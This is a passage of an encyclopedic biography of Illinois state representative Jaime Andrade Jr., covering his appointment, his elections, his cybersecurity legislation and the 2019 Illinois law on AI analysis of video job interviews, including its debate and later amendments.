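# Jaime Andrade Jr.: Illinois State Representative and Sponsor of Early AI Hiring Laws

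## From ward aide to state representative, 1998 to 2016

Jaime M. Andrade Jr. is a Democratic member of the Illinois House of Representatives from the Northwest Side of Chicago. He took his seat in August 2013 and represents the 40th District, which includes parts of Albany Park, Irving Park and Avondale. In 2019 he sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, one of the first US laws on the use of AI in hiring. He lost the Democratic primary on 17 March 2026, and his term ends on 13 January 2027.

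The Illinois General Assembly, the state's legislature, consists of a House and a Senate and numbers its two-year terms. Andrade joined partway through the 98th, and the current term is the 104th. To propose a law, a member files a bill and becomes its chief sponsor, responsible for guiding it through the chamber and defending it in debate. A committee that controls which bills advance (Rules in the House, Assignments in the Senate) then sends the bill to a standing committee, a permanent group of legislators that hears bills on one subject and votes on whether the full chamber should consider them. Members can amend the bill on the floor at its second reading, and they vote on it at the third. The other chamber then repeats the process with its own chief sponsor. If it changes the text, the first chamber must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The bill becomes a Public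 Act once the governor signs it. Many bills stall in committee, and those still pending when the two-year term ends expire.

### Work for Richard Mell, and DePaul

Andrade came to the House from a ward office. Chicago elects one alderman, or city council member, from each of its 50 wards, and Richard Mell represented the 33rd Ward from 1975 to 2013. From 1976 he was also its Democratic committeeman, the elected official who runs the party in the ward, according to Nadig Newspapers' *Wins in primary scored by off ballot politicians*.

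Biographies of Andrade give both 1998 and 2000 as the start of his time with Mell and the council, but the dates refer to different jobs. Vote Smart, which compiles biographies of candidates, lists him as an assistant in Mell's ward office from 1998, a legislative aide to the council's Committee on Committees, Rules and Ethics from 2000, and the council's assistant sergeant-at-arms from 2011. He left all three posts in 2013. Local news reports give him a longer tenure with Mell. Nadig Newspapers' *Madigan's master plan seen in state rep races* describes him as a 17-year Mell staffer, and Cox (2013), in *Deb Mell's Replacement Takes Pay Cut to Join General Assembly*, gives the figure as 20 years. Andrade told Cox that Mell's staff first recruited him two decades earlier, when he was working for one of Mell's opponents and had proved "a thorn in our side." He may have done political work for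 Mell for some years before joining the ward office's payroll, which would reconcile the figures, but this is a guess.

According to Vote Smart, Andrade studied for a bachelor's degree in accountancy at DePaul University in Chicago from 2010 to 2014, finishing it as a sitting legislator. He started a master's in 2015 and, according to BallotReady's *Jaime M. Andrade Jr*, completed it in 2021. His official biography, the Illinois General Assembly's *Jaime M. Andrade, Jr. (D)*, gives the master's subject as audit and advisory services.

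### The appointment of August 2013

The House vacancy followed Alderman Richard Mell's retirement from the City Council. Mayor Rahm Emanuel accepted his resignation on 3 July 2013 and promised an "open process" to find a successor, according to the Chicago Mayor's Press Office's *33rd Ward Alderman Richard Mell to Retire* (2013). Mell lobbied openly for his daughter Deb, who had represented the 40th District in the House since 2009. She was one of twelve applicants, and Emanuel chose her on 24 July. She gave up her House seat early that morning, as Chooljian reported in *Rep. Mell appointed to father's city council seat*. The council confirmed her the same day by 43 votes to 1, according to *Deb Mell Named New 33rd Ward Alderman* (Wetli and Cox, 2013).

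When an Illinois House seat becomes vacant, the departing member's party appoints a replacement within 30 days, without a special election, according to Justia's *Election Code. Article 25* (2005). In Cook County, which contains Chicago, the party's committeemen from every ward or township that overlaps the district choose the replacement, according to Justia's *Election Code. Article 8* (2023). Each committeeman casts one vote for every vote the departing legislator won in the committeeman's part of the district at the last general election, and an appointment needs a majority of that total. If a legislator won 40 percent of her votes in one ward, that ward's committeeman would cast 40 percent of the votes for her replacement.

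Mell had resigned as alderman but not as committeeman, so he helped choose his daughter's successor. Nadig Newspapers reported that the district spanned seven wards in 2014, with 24 of its 72 precincts in the 33rd. Mell's exact weight in the decision is unclear, but a third of the precincts suggests that he had a large share, though probably not a majority, and may have needed at least one ally.

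The committeemen picked Andrade on 12 August, 19 days after the seat fell vacant. GoPride's *Dick Mell aide to succeed Rep. Deb Mell* (2013) identifies the other two applicants as Mel Ferrand, a Chicago Public Schools librarian and union activist, and Audrey Cosgrove, an attorney. The choice probably surprised few people, since Dick Mell had already said he wanted Andrade in the seat.

Ferrand objected at once. In a statement to the Windy City Times, for which she took photographs, she said the committeemen had missed a chance to send to Springfield someone "not male, a lawyer, a businessman, white or otherwise politically connected." Andrade was neither a lawyer nor a businessman, but the charge that he was politically connected was hard to rebut. Aaron Goldstein, an attorney who ran against him the next spring, called the appointment "the ultimate example of machine politics" in ChicagoTalks'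 *40th District is a race for the future of the community*. In Chicago, the machine is the Democratic organization that trades jobs and nominations for loyal work at election time.

Other complaints that summer concerned Deb Mell's appointment to the city council, which opened the state House seat that Andrade filled. Alderman Bob Fioretti, who cast the only vote against her, told his colleagues, "We are not a monarchy." Alderman Nicholas Sposato said the process "felt like a sham," according to DNAinfo's *Aldermen Skip Vote on State Rep. Deb Mell's Appointment to Replace Dad* (2013), but he endorsed Andrade in 2016. Rich Miller, who writes the Illinois politics newsletter Capitol Fax, called the handover from father to daughter "obviously wired from the very beginning" in *Mell replaces Mell* (2013).

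But the committeemen followed the law as it stood and chose a man with 15 years' experience of ward and council business. He took a pay cut to accept, from almost $90,000 a year to $67,000 before furlough days. "No one sent me to Mell," he told Cox, describing himself as the son of a working immigrant family who had made his own way up. He also had to face Democratic voters within about seven months, and he said he knew the job could be temporary.

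His first important votes were mixed evidence of his independence. He had promised to keep up Deb Mell's support for same-sex marriage, and he signed on as a sponsor of Senate Bill 10, which legalized it in Illinois that November. In December he voted for a pension reform that the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), the largest union of state workers, opposed. The *Chicago Tribune* had been ready to attack another insider appointment but found him "pretty gutsy" and endorsed him, in an editorial that Capitol Fax reprinted in *About today's endorsements* (2014). The pension vote was good evidence that he would cross a powerful union but weaker evidence that he would cross his party's leaders, since House Speaker Michael Madigan backed him "to the hilt" (Miller, *Drenched in irony*, 2014).

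The legislature has since opened up the procedure somewhat. Committee members still cast weighted votes, but the Illinois General Assembly's *General Assembly vacancies*, last amended in 2021, requires them to publish their names, the time and place of their meeting and how to apply, and to let the public attend. The 2005 text required none of this.

### The primaries of 2014 and 2016

The 40th District is so heavily Democratic that the primary has usually decided who wins the seat. Six candidates planned to attend a forum in Irving Park in February 2014, a month before that year's primary. Wetli (2014) reported in *At 40th District Candidate Forum, Hopefuls Tout Independence, Blast Machine* that the contenders presented themselves as independent of the machine. Ferrand, one of the six, had lost her place on the ballot in January, which left Andrade with four opponents on it.

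Andrade's strongest opponent was Nancy Schiavone, a lawyer and the Democratic committeeman of the neighboring 35th Ward. Unions angry about the pension vote spent more than $100,000 on mailers and television advertisements for her. The county party endorsed Andrade, and Madigan supported him. Yet someone sent voters a mailer that surrounded Schiavone's face with photographs of Mell, Madigan and the county party chairman, Joe Berrios, as though she were the machine's candidate. All three men actually backed Andrade, and Miller based his headline on that irony.

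Andrade won 50.4 percent of the vote on election night and 50.2 percent in the final count. Schiavone took about 27 percent, and Goldstein, Wendy Jo Harmston and Mark Pasieka shared the rest. Nadig Newspapers' analysis credited Mell's ward with the victory, and the early returns in DNAinfo partly support this. Andrade led Schiavone by 1,447 votes to 542 in that ward, the 33rd, which supplied just over half of his 2,840 votes. Outside the ward, he still led her by 1,393 to 993. Mell's organization turned his comfortable lead into a majority, but he needed only a plurality, which he had without the ward's votes. Madigan and the county party also supported him beyond the 33rd Ward, so these figures do not show how he would have done with no organization behind him. He ran unopposed in November.

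In 2016 Andrade faced a single challenger, Harish Patel, and won by 59 percent to 41. Nearly 21,700 people voted in the race, which fell in a presidential year, compared with about 5,800 two years before. The Illinois Federation of Teachers, which had backed Schiavone in 2014, endorsed Andrade this time.

He kept the seat with little trouble until 2026. Ballotpedia's *Jaime Andrade* lists one contested primary in those years, which he won against Syamala Krishnamsetty in 2020 by 65 percent to 35. It also lists one Republican opponent, Patrycja Karlin, whom he defeated in November 2024 with 83.5 percent of the vote.

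### Schools, housing and the first bills

When Andrade took office, he told the *Chicago Sun-Times* that he would concentrate on education and housing, as the Daily Herald's *Former Mell aide selected for legislative seat* also reported. He told Cox that these were the main concerns of Albany Park. The program he announced did not include technology. A month later, at a meeting covered by DNAinfo's *State Rep. Andrade on Charters* (2013), residents of Irving Park pressed him about charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of the school district. Chicago Public Schools had designated their area for more of these schools. "I think we need to promote the schools we have," Andrade answered, and he argued that the local Roosevelt High School needed "every penny" it could get.

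In his first term, Andrade sat on eight committees, including Housing, Mass Transit and Economic Development. In 2015 he became vice chair of a committee on economic development and housing. He did not sit on a technology committee until 2017, when he began chairing one he had created.

Andrade's first-term bills covered a range of subjects. The 2013 and 2014 edition of the Illinois General Assembly's *Jaime M. Andrade, Jr. (D)* lists eight House bills with him as chief sponsor. Three became law, all in the summer of 2014: one on Medicaid payments to nursing homes, one on legal indemnity for the state's appellate prosecutors and one on annuities in the municipal pension fund. The five that died included bills on bicycle sharing and insurance coverage for prescriptions. One of the five is labeled "LOCAL GOVERNMENT-TECH." In Illinois bill titles, "TECH" stands for a technical change, often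 a trivial edit that holds a place for later text, so the label is not an early sign of his interest in technology.

The best-known measure of his first term, Illinois's 2014 ban on microbeads, started as such a placeholder. Microbeads are plastic particles less than five millimeters across that manufacturers put in face scrubs, shampoos and toothpastes. They pass through sewage treatment plants into lakes and rivers, where they collect pollutants and can harm fish. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2727* (2014) shows that Andrade had a real part in the law, but a narrower one than accounts of his career suggest when they credit him with passing it, as they often do.

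State Senator Linda Holmes filed the bill in January 2014 as a minor edit to an environmental statute, and Heather Steans took over as chief sponsor in February. In March Steans replaced the entire text with a ban on microbeads, which she then revised. The Senate passed the bill 54 to 0 on 8 April. Andrade became chief sponsor in the House the next day, when the main provisions were already in place.

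Andrade made one important change to the bill. The Senate's version exempted over-the-counter drugs, a category that depends on a product's label and can include ordinary bathroom products. His amendment brought these drugs under the ban but gave their makers an extra year. The House adopted it on 21 May and passed the bill the next day by 116 votes to 0. The amended bill went back to the Senate, which concurred by 55 to 0, and Governor Pat Quinn signed it on 9 June.

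The finished law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 098-0638*, required companies to stop making personal care products with microbeads by the end of 2017 and shops to stop accepting them for sale by the end of 2018. Each deadline was a year later for over-the-counter drugs. A first violation could cost up to $1,000 and later ones up to $2,500.

Those terms were easy for an industry that had already begun looking for substitutes, which helps explain why nobody in either chamber voted no. The manufacturers' trade association, the Personal Care Products Council, applauded the Council of State Governments' choice of the Illinois act as a model for other states and named Steans and Andrade as the act's sponsors. Congress passed a national ban in December 2015.

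## Leading the House technology committee from 2017, and later posts

### A new committee

Andrade began his third term in January 2017 as chair of a new standing committee on Cybersecurity, Data Analytics and IT. The House lists its standing committees in the rules it adopts at the start of each two-year term, so the committee was probably created by the rules for the 100th General Assembly. Majority leader Barbara Flynn Currie sponsored those rules, which passed 63 to 53 on 24 January, according to LegiScan's *IL HR0046*. According to his official Illinois General Assembly biography, however, Andrade "created" the committee.

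Both can be true if Andrade asked for the committee and the Speaker agreed to it. Three committees came about that way in January 2025, when the current Speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, agreed to create them "in consultation with members," according to a press release reprinted in *Speaker Welch announces new committee chairs* (Miller, 2025). Madigan, who was Speaker in 2017, may have granted a similar request from Andrade. The biography is weak evidence for this because its wording probably came from Andrade's office, but his appointment as chair is consistent with it.

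The Illinois House of Representatives' *HR0059*, a 2019 resolution that restated the 2017 rules with some changes, required House committee chairs to be in at least their third term in the legislature. A partial term that began with an appointment counted as a term. If this requirement already applied in 2017, as seems likely, Andrade first became eligible to chair a House committee that January.

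His reasons are harder to establish. Technology was not among the priorities he announced in 2013, and his accountancy training only weakly suggests an interest in it. He came closest to explaining them in a statement about one of his first cybersecurity bills, in an April 2017 press release from the Illinois House Democrats. "Residents of the state are trusting us with personal data," he said, and he pointed to a rise in the hacking of public information over the previous few years.

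Two recent events may have helped his case. In 2016, Governor Bruce Rauner, a Republican, had created a Department of Innovation and Technology by executive order to consolidate the computer systems of many state agencies, and the House had no committee devoted to overseeing such work. On 29 December 2016, the federal government published "Grizzly Steppe," a report on Russian hacking. Any influence of either event on Andrade is a guess, though most of the cybersecurity bills he filed as chair concerned the new department.

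The committee started with 11 members and a fairly technical agenda. In March 2017 it voted 7 to 0 for a task force on blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2017). Its agenda later widened to issues more familiar to voters. Bills before it in 2023 covered social media moderation, TikTok use on state property, data privacy and an AI task force, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *DeLuca Named Vice Chairperson of House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, IT Committee* (2023). In March 2025 it approved another bill on an AI task force by 12 to 0, with Andrade voting yes, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025).

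Ballotpedia lists Andrade as chair in 2017, 2019 and 2020. A press release from the Illinois House Democrats gives him the same title in 2018, so he probably held the post for four years without a break. He was therefore chair when he sponsored the Video Interview Act in 2019.

### The cybersecurity bills

Andrade filed his first two cybersecurity measures on 10 February 2017. One of them, House Joint Resolution 27, would have set up a task force to study cybersecurity in Illinois. A joint resolution needs the approval of both chambers but not the governor's signature. The resolution gave the task force until 1 January 2018 to report and allowed it to hold some hearings in private and withhold classified information.

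The resolution went on 7 March to Andrade's committee, which never voted on it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HJR 27 100th General Assembly*. It expired when the term ended on 8 January 2019.

He seems to have given it up in favor of a colleague's version. In May 2017 André Thapedi, another Democrat, filed House Joint Resolution 59, which proposed a task force with the narrower job of reviewing the Grizzly Steppe report and deciding whether Illinois should follow its recommendations. Andrade became a chief co-sponsor the same day. Eight days later his committee approved the resolution 11 to 0, and the House adopted it in June. The Senate did not agree until 31 May 2018, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HJR 59 100th General Assembly*. The House voted 108 to 0 the following spring to extend the task force's life, but the Illinois General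 Assembly's *Bill Status of HJR 1 101st General Assembly* lists no action by the Senate.

Andrade's other measure of 10 February, House Bill 3737, would have created a Division of Cybersecurity Inspection in the technology department to check state agencies' websites for security flaws. If the division found a flaw, it could have ordered the agency to shut the site down until the agency fixed it. Andrade narrowed the bill in committee to agencies under the governor, which left out separately elected officials such as the attorney general. The committee approved it 10 to 0, and the House passed it 103 to 0 on 7 April.

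In the Senate, chief sponsor Iris Martinez replaced the bill's whole text, removing the inspectors and their power to close websites. Her version created an office under a statewide chief information security officer, who would set minimum security controls and coordinate the agencies' defenses. A second amendment required the office to assess risks from outside suppliers and from equipment, including printers. The Senate passed this version 49 to 0 on 29 May.

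To pass the legislature, the bill now needed only the House's concurrence. Andrade filed the motions on 30 May, a day before the regular session ended. The Rules Committee sent them to the Executive Committee instead of the committee Andrade led, and they went no further. The bill returned to the Rules Committee in September and expired in January 2019. Nobody had voted against it at any stage, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3737 100th General Assembly*. The official history gives no reason for the failure. The bill may have failed because time was short, or because it would take effect only if a separate measure, Senate Bill 1606, became law.

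One cybersecurity bill from the committee did become law that year. House Bill 2371, filed by Welch, who became Speaker four years later, requires state employees under the governor to take annual training on recognizing phishing scams, preventing spyware infections and identity theft, and responding to data breaches. A press release from the Illinois House Democrats called the bill "Andrade-backed" and said it would make Illinois the 15th state with mandatory training of this kind. Andrade became a chief co-sponsor only on 16 March 2017, the day the House passed the bill and a week after his committee approved it by 8 to 1. Rauner signed it in August as Public Act 100-0040, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2371 100th General Assembly*, and the requirement began on 1 January 2018.

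In February 2018 Andrade revived the idea of a statewide security officer in House Bill 5093, which contained only that proposal. Two days later he filed a broader bill, House Bill 5611, to write Rauner's technology department, which was still based on an executive order, into state law. In committee he added the security office to that bill too. The House passed House Bill 5611 by 110 to 0 in April, and the Senate passed it unchanged by 50 to 0 in May. Rauner signed it on 20 July as Public Act 100-0611, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5611 100th General Assembly*.

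The security office already existed, although the House Democrats' press release that year described the bill as establishing it. The office had opened shortly after the department did, according to Government Technology's *Illinois Makes Its IT Department a Permanent Fixture*, and Chris Hill was the state's chief information security officer when Rauner signed the bill, according to StateScoop's *Illinois makes its statewide technology agency a permanent part of government*. The act gave both the department and the office a firmer legal footing. This was useful in the summer of 2018 because forecasters expected Rauner to lose the coming election, and his successor might have wanted to reorganize the department. Rauner lost to J.B. Pritzker, and the security office's statute is still in force. The House has since passed Abdelnasser Rashid's House Bill 1631, which would make local governments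 name a contact to work with the security officer, according to the Illinois House Democrats.

That left House Bill 5093 without a purpose, so Andrade turned it into a set of corrections to the larger bill. The new text exempted the Illinois Student Assistance Commission, which administers college grants, from transferring its IT work to the department. It also made clear that the courts, the legislature and separately elected state officials did not have to transfer theirs. The bill became Public Act 100-1169 on 4 January 2019, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 5093 100th General Assembly*.

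### The limits of a chair's power

As chair, Andrade ran the committee's hearings and largely decided which of its bills came up for a vote. These cybersecurity measures received only one no vote in committee or on the floor of either chamber, and it was against the training bill. The committee held regular hearings on cybersecurity and fixed bills before they reached the floor, but it could not get House Bill 3737 the hearing it still needed elsewhere.

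The Rules Committee, which assigns the bills, has five members, three of them from the majority party. Nowicki (2019), in *House Rules Committee to maintain power in legislative process*, reported an argument over its power. Tom Demmer, a Republican member, complained that forcing a bill out of the committee required support from three-fifths of each party's caucus, a higher threshold than the House sets for an amendment to the state constitution. Greg Harris, its Democratic chair, answered that somebody had to sort more than 6,000 bills a year and that only one bill filed on time had not been assigned.

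Harris's figure is a fair reply to the charge that the committee buries bills at the outset. It does not cover a case like House Bill 3737, which received its first assignment within three weeks and stalled after both chambers had passed it. Andrade's position gave him no control over the Executive Committee's agenda or the calendar, whose deadlines the Speaker sets. The Speaker also appoints every chair, so a chair has good reason not to fight him over a single bill.

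Andrade's committee work helped House Bill 5611 succeed a year later. He added the security office to the bill before it left the House, and the Senate accepted the text unchanged, so he needed no concurrence vote. He also had Demmer and another Republican, Keith Wheeler, as chief co-sponsors before the committee voted. But the main attraction was probably the rest of the bill, which gave a Republican governor a permanent version of a department he had created. Andrade was already chairman in 2017, when the proposal for a security office failed without that help.

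"A chair position is only as effective as the body of members," Andrade said in an Illinois House Democrats press release in early 2023. The remark was gracious to his new colleagues, though his committee's members had not been the obstacle in 2017.

### Leadership and later committees

Welch succeeded Madigan as Speaker in January 2021. On 21 January, he named Andrade one of seven assistant majority leaders, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *Welch Announces Appointments to House Democratic Leadership Team* (2021). Under the House rules, these leaders have whatever powers the Speaker delegates to them, so the title alone is weak evidence of Andrade's influence.

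A week later Welch named Lamont Robinson chair of the technology committee (Illinois House Democrats, 2021), and Andrade stayed on as an ordinary member. Andrade's promotion did not in itself require him to step down as chair, because Marcus Evans, another new assistant leader, chaired the Labor and Commerce Committee at the same time.

After the 2022 mass shooting at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park, a Chicago suburb, Welch chose Andrade to lead a House working group on social media and online extremism. He and eight other representatives were to propose legislation on online extremism and its links with mental health and gun violence. Andrade argued that public policy had fallen behind the ways people become radicalized online, but he also called the problem "complex and ill-understood," according to the Illinois House Democrats. A working group can recommend a bill but, unlike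 a standing committee, cannot send one to the floor.

House Bill 3731, which Andrade sponsored, would have required the technology department to protect the online accounts of state agencies and elected officials from impersonators, but it died on 10 January 2023 without becoming law, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3731 102nd General Assembly*. The same announcement described the bill as one that "establishes stricter cybersecurity" protections.

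Andrade also lost his place in the leadership that month. Emanuel Chris Welch's *Speaker Welch Hosts Leadership Retreat, Announces Committee Chairs for 103rd General Assembly* does not list him on the team for 2023 and 2024 and gives no reason. Some of his press releases still called him Assistant Majority Leader in their contact details after he lost the title.

He became chair of the Transportation: Vehicles and Safety Committee instead. In the Illinois House Democrats' announcement, he said he would focus on electric and autonomous vehicles and work with Alexi Giannoulias, the new Illinois secretary of state, whose office licenses drivers and registers cars. "Electric vehicles and autonomous cars pose a challenge to current laws," Andrade said. He wanted the state to get ahead of the technology to protect motorists and "spur innovation."

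These remarks are too general to show what he thought the law should be. He did not say whether Illinois should allow driverless cars, or who should be held responsible for a crash. The announcement cited as an accomplishment a law against the theft of catalytic converters, exhaust parts that thieves cut out of parked cars for their metal.

Andrade still sits on both committees in the 104th General Assembly. Edgar González Jr., who served in Andrade's working group on extremism, chairs the technology committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee*. González is also an assistant majority leader. *House Democratic Caucus Leadership*, the list Welch (2025) sent to his members, again does not include Andrade. Andrade kept working on technology after Robinson replaced him as chair. House Bill 3773, his law on AI discrimination in employment,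 passed more than three years later, in 2024.

He now holds a smaller technology post. He heads the House Data Privacy and Analytics Subcommittee, which has two other members, the Democrat Anthony DeLuca and the Republican Jeff Keicher, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Data Privacy and Analytics Subcommittee*. All three also sit on González's committee.

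## The 2019 law on AI in video job interviews, and its 2021 amendment

### A class at DePaul

In a graduate data analytics class at DePaul, Andrade learned that software could use facial expressions to help employers choose whom to hire, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. He discussed it with a professor, researched it himself and concluded that "people should have a right to know this is happening." He was chairing the House technology committee at the time, and on 13 February 2019 he filed House Bill 2557, which became the Video Interview Act.

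Applicants followed a web link and recorded answers to a fixed set of questions, with no interviewer present. Software then scored their choice of words, tone of voice, body language and facial expressions, including "microexpressions" that last a fraction of a second. The employer and the software's vendor set the standard for a good score by training the program on the attributes of people who already did that particular job well. Applicants advanced or were rejected based on their scores, according to the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes advances*.

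Employers liked the software because it could cut thousands of applicants to a short list quickly and with fewer recruiters. Bloomberg Law's *‘Hiring Robots’ Restrictions Passed by Illinois Legislature* (2019) reported that, by some accounts, hundreds of employers across the country were using it by May 2019. Delta Air Lines used a system from HireVue, a Utah company, to hire flight attendants. But a program that learns from a company's best current employees may favor applicants who talk and smile as they do, which puts other applicants at a disadvantage if those employees come mostly from one group.

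### The House debate of 27 March 2019

The bill went to the Labor and Commerce Committee instead of Andrade's own, and passed there 25 to 0. It reached the House floor on 27 March. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2019) records a livelier exchange there than the committee vote suggested.

Andrade told members that companies were already "analyzing your face and your motions" without the applicant's knowledge. He said a hotel, which he did not name, had received 48,000 applications and automatically rejected 28,000 based on a three-minute video. According to Andrade, the software used 500,000 data points and the result had "nothing to do with the answers." That last claim was probably overstated, since such programs commonly scored the applicant's words as well.

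Republicans mostly wanted to know how much work the bill would make for employers. Mark Batinick asked whether the notice could be verbal, and Andrade said it could. Keith Wheeler asked whether the bill was "really just a notification mandate." "Yeah, that's it," Andrade replied, although it also required consent and the destruction of videos, as he told other members. C.D. Davidsmeyer asked whether he could do the interview through a Ring doorbell. ("Possibly, yes.")

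Andrade's answer to Batinick did not match his bill, which then required notice "in writing" and "written consent." He had opened by saying for the record that he did not want to create paperwork. Courts sometimes consult a sponsor's statements when a law is unclear, but "in writing" is fairly clear, so his assurance would probably have helped employers little if the Senate had left the words in.

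The hardest questions came from a fellow Democrat, Mary Flowers of Chicago, who asked who the model employees were. If they included no Black or Hispanic workers, she argued, the software would compare her expressions with other people's and reject her, and she could not sue because the employer would blame the software. She thought the bill would make this worse by giving employers "a way out," because an employer accused of discrimination could answer that it had made the telephone call the law required.

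Andrade agreed with her about the danger of bias, but said that the bill "does not legalize it" and that employers were already using the tools without telling anyone. He called the bill a baby step. He had filed another bill to stop employers from using data that could indirectly reveal a person's race, such as where someone shops, but it had stalled while legislators prepared a larger ethics package. He later pursued the same idea in House Bills 1811 and 3773.

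Andrade was right on the legal point. Nothing in House Bill 2557 excused discrimination or shielded an employer from a civil rights claim. Flowers was also wrong to say that she would never receive a notice, since the bill required one for every applicant before the interview. But her underlying complaint was sound. The notice would tell applicants that software was going to evaluate them, but nobody would learn whether it rated Black applicants more harshly than white ones, so an employer could comply with the bill while using a biased program.

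Ann Williams, another Democrat, asked whether the bill restricted what companies did with the 500,000 data points. Andrade answered that it only gave notice of an existing practice, but in his closing remarks he corrected himself and pointed to a section limiting who could see the videos. This only partly answered her question, because the section covers the videos and does not mention scores or other data that a program extracts from them.

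The House passed the bill by 101 votes to 3, with 4 members voting present. TechTarget counted Flowers among the opponents.

### The Senate amendment

Businesses noticed the bill after the House vote. Tyler Diers, who lobbied on technology for the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, told TechTarget that clients of the chamber asked for changes. The main request concerned the bill's requirement that employers erase every video within 30 days of completing the hiring process. Diers said this kept employers from using the interviews "to make the software better," and that some applicants might want the company to keep a video for their next application.

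Iris Martinez, who had rewritten Andrade's cybersecurity bill two years earlier, was again his chief Senate sponsor. On 16 May she filed an amendment that met the chamber's request on deletion and loosened several other requirements. The table compares the bill as Andrade filed it, in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2557* (2019), with the final text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*.

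| Subject | Andrade's bill, February 2019 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the interview | In writing | In any form |
| What the notice covers | AI may analyze the applicant's facial expressions | AI may analyze the applicant's video interview |
| Explanation | An information sheet on how the AI works and what characteristics it uses | Information on how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses |
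| Consent | Written | In any form |
| Who may see the video | People whose expertise is necessary to evaluate the applicant | People whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant |
| Deletion | Every video, within 30 days after hiring ends | Only if the applicant asks, within 30 days of the request |

Most of these changes favored employers. Without a written notice or signed consent, an applicant who later says nobody told her about the software has only her word against the company's. Applicants can also easily miss the deletion right, because the law does not require employers to mention it.

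One change, however, broadened the notice to refer to the "video interview" instead of only facial expressions. Under the original wording, an applicant might not have realized that the program was also scoring her voice and vocabulary.

It is unclear how much of the amendment the chamber wrote. TechTarget says the deletion change was made at the chamber's request, but Andrade had already told the House he wanted looser rules on paperwork, so he may not have needed persuading on those.

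The Senate adopted the amendment on 23 May and passed the bill minutes later by 58 to 0. Martinez offered to answer questions, but nobody asked any, according to the Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2019). Andrade then needed the House's concurrence, the step at which House Bill 3737 had died in 2017. This time the Rules Committee sent his motion to the Labor and Commerce Committee, which approved it a day later by 28 to 0. The House, where three members had voted no in March, concurred on 29 May by 115 to 0. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 9 August, and it took effect on 1 January 2020, according to LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019).

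### How the law applies to one applicant

Suppose a Chicago hotel asks a woman applying for a front-desk job to record a video that software will score. The law applies because the job is in Illinois, regardless of where the company has its headquarters. Before asking for the video, the hotel must tell her that it may use AI to analyze the interview and consider her fitness for the job. It must also explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, such as tone of voice, and get her consent to the evaluation it has described.

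If she refuses, the hotel may not use AI to evaluate her. The law does not specify what should happen to her application after that. The hotel could ask a recruiter to watch her video or invite her to a conventional interview, but the law does not require either, and the hotel could apparently reject her instead.

If she agrees and records the video, the hotel may share it only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to assess her, such as the software vendor. She can at any point ask the hotel to delete the video. The hotel then has 30 days to delete it and to instruct everyone who received a copy to delete theirs, including electronic backups. Those recipients must comply. The law gives her no right to see her score, learn why the hotel rejected her or have a person review the decision.

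### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not define artificial intelligence, so employers cannot be sure whether it covers some interview software. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2019), the Act seemed to cover software that scores an applicant's tone and expressions, and might also cover programs that only transcribe the interview or edit the video down to its key moments.

The Act also sets no penalty for violations, assigns no agency to enforce it and gives applicants no express right to sue. Hunton's *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted before the governor signed the bill that it lacked both regulatory enforcement and a damages remedy, and neither was added. An applicant could still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination, but the Video Interview Act gives her no obvious way to make an employer provide the notice.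 Andrade seems to have considered the law incomplete. He told TechTarget that he expected more legislation, including a right to sue for people who believed they had suffered discrimination.

The law requires employers to explain "how the artificial intelligence works," but Alston & Bird pointed out that an employer probably does not know the details of the algorithm, and that even the vendor may not know all of them. The firm expected employers to describe what the software did instead of how it did it. Andrade more or less conceded the problem when he complained that "no one except HireVue knows what they're looking for or how it's done." If that was true, the hotels and airlines that bought HireVue's product could give applicants only a vague account of it.

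The limit on sharing could also undermine the chamber's reason for seeking the deletion change. Diers wanted employers to keep videos to improve the software, but Alston & Bird thought the limit might stop vendors from training their programs on the videos, since training is not necessary to evaluate the applicant. The Act leaves unclear whether vendors may do so.

### Consent, bias and the case against a ban

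Ifeoma Ajunwa, then an assistant professor at Cornell University who studied employment discrimination by automated systems, supported the notice and consent requirements. But she warned that "the meaningfulness of such consent is diluted by the power imbalance" between someone who needs a job and the company offering it. The law's text supports her point, because an employer that may reject anyone who refuses needs little other pressure to get consent. The best reply is that notice has some value even when consent is not really free, because an applicant who knows about the software can prepare for it and can complain afterward if she thinks it was unfair to her.

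Ajunwa also wanted the law to make employers keep hiring data so that independent auditors could examine their systems. This conflicts with deleting videos, which protects applicants' privacy but removes evidence that might expose a biased program. Andrade's original bill would have erased all the videos within weeks. The amendment the chamber wanted may therefore have preserved more of what auditors would need, though the Act neither requires employers to keep videos nor gives auditors access to them.

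HireVue supported the law. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told TechTarget that candidates "should have full transparency" and defended the company's testing for adverse impact, meaning a hiring method's tendency to reject one group more often than another. Delta's head of recruitment, Jennifer Carpenter, said her team also checked the software's recommendations for adverse impact and had seen a "remarkable improvement" in equal opportunity. Both had an interest in the product's reputation, and TechTarget reported no figures for either claim. HireVue's support is stronger evidence that the law would put little burden on vendors than that their software was fair.

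Andrade favored disclosure first and more research into the technology's effects, rather than a ban on AI in hiring. He was concerned about cultural differences. He said people in some cultures make less eye contact or smile less, and asked whether that would "knock them out of any customer service position." Disclosure alone cannot show whether the software rejects some groups more often. That requires counting who gets through, which he tried to require of employers in his next bill on the subject.

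### House Bill 53

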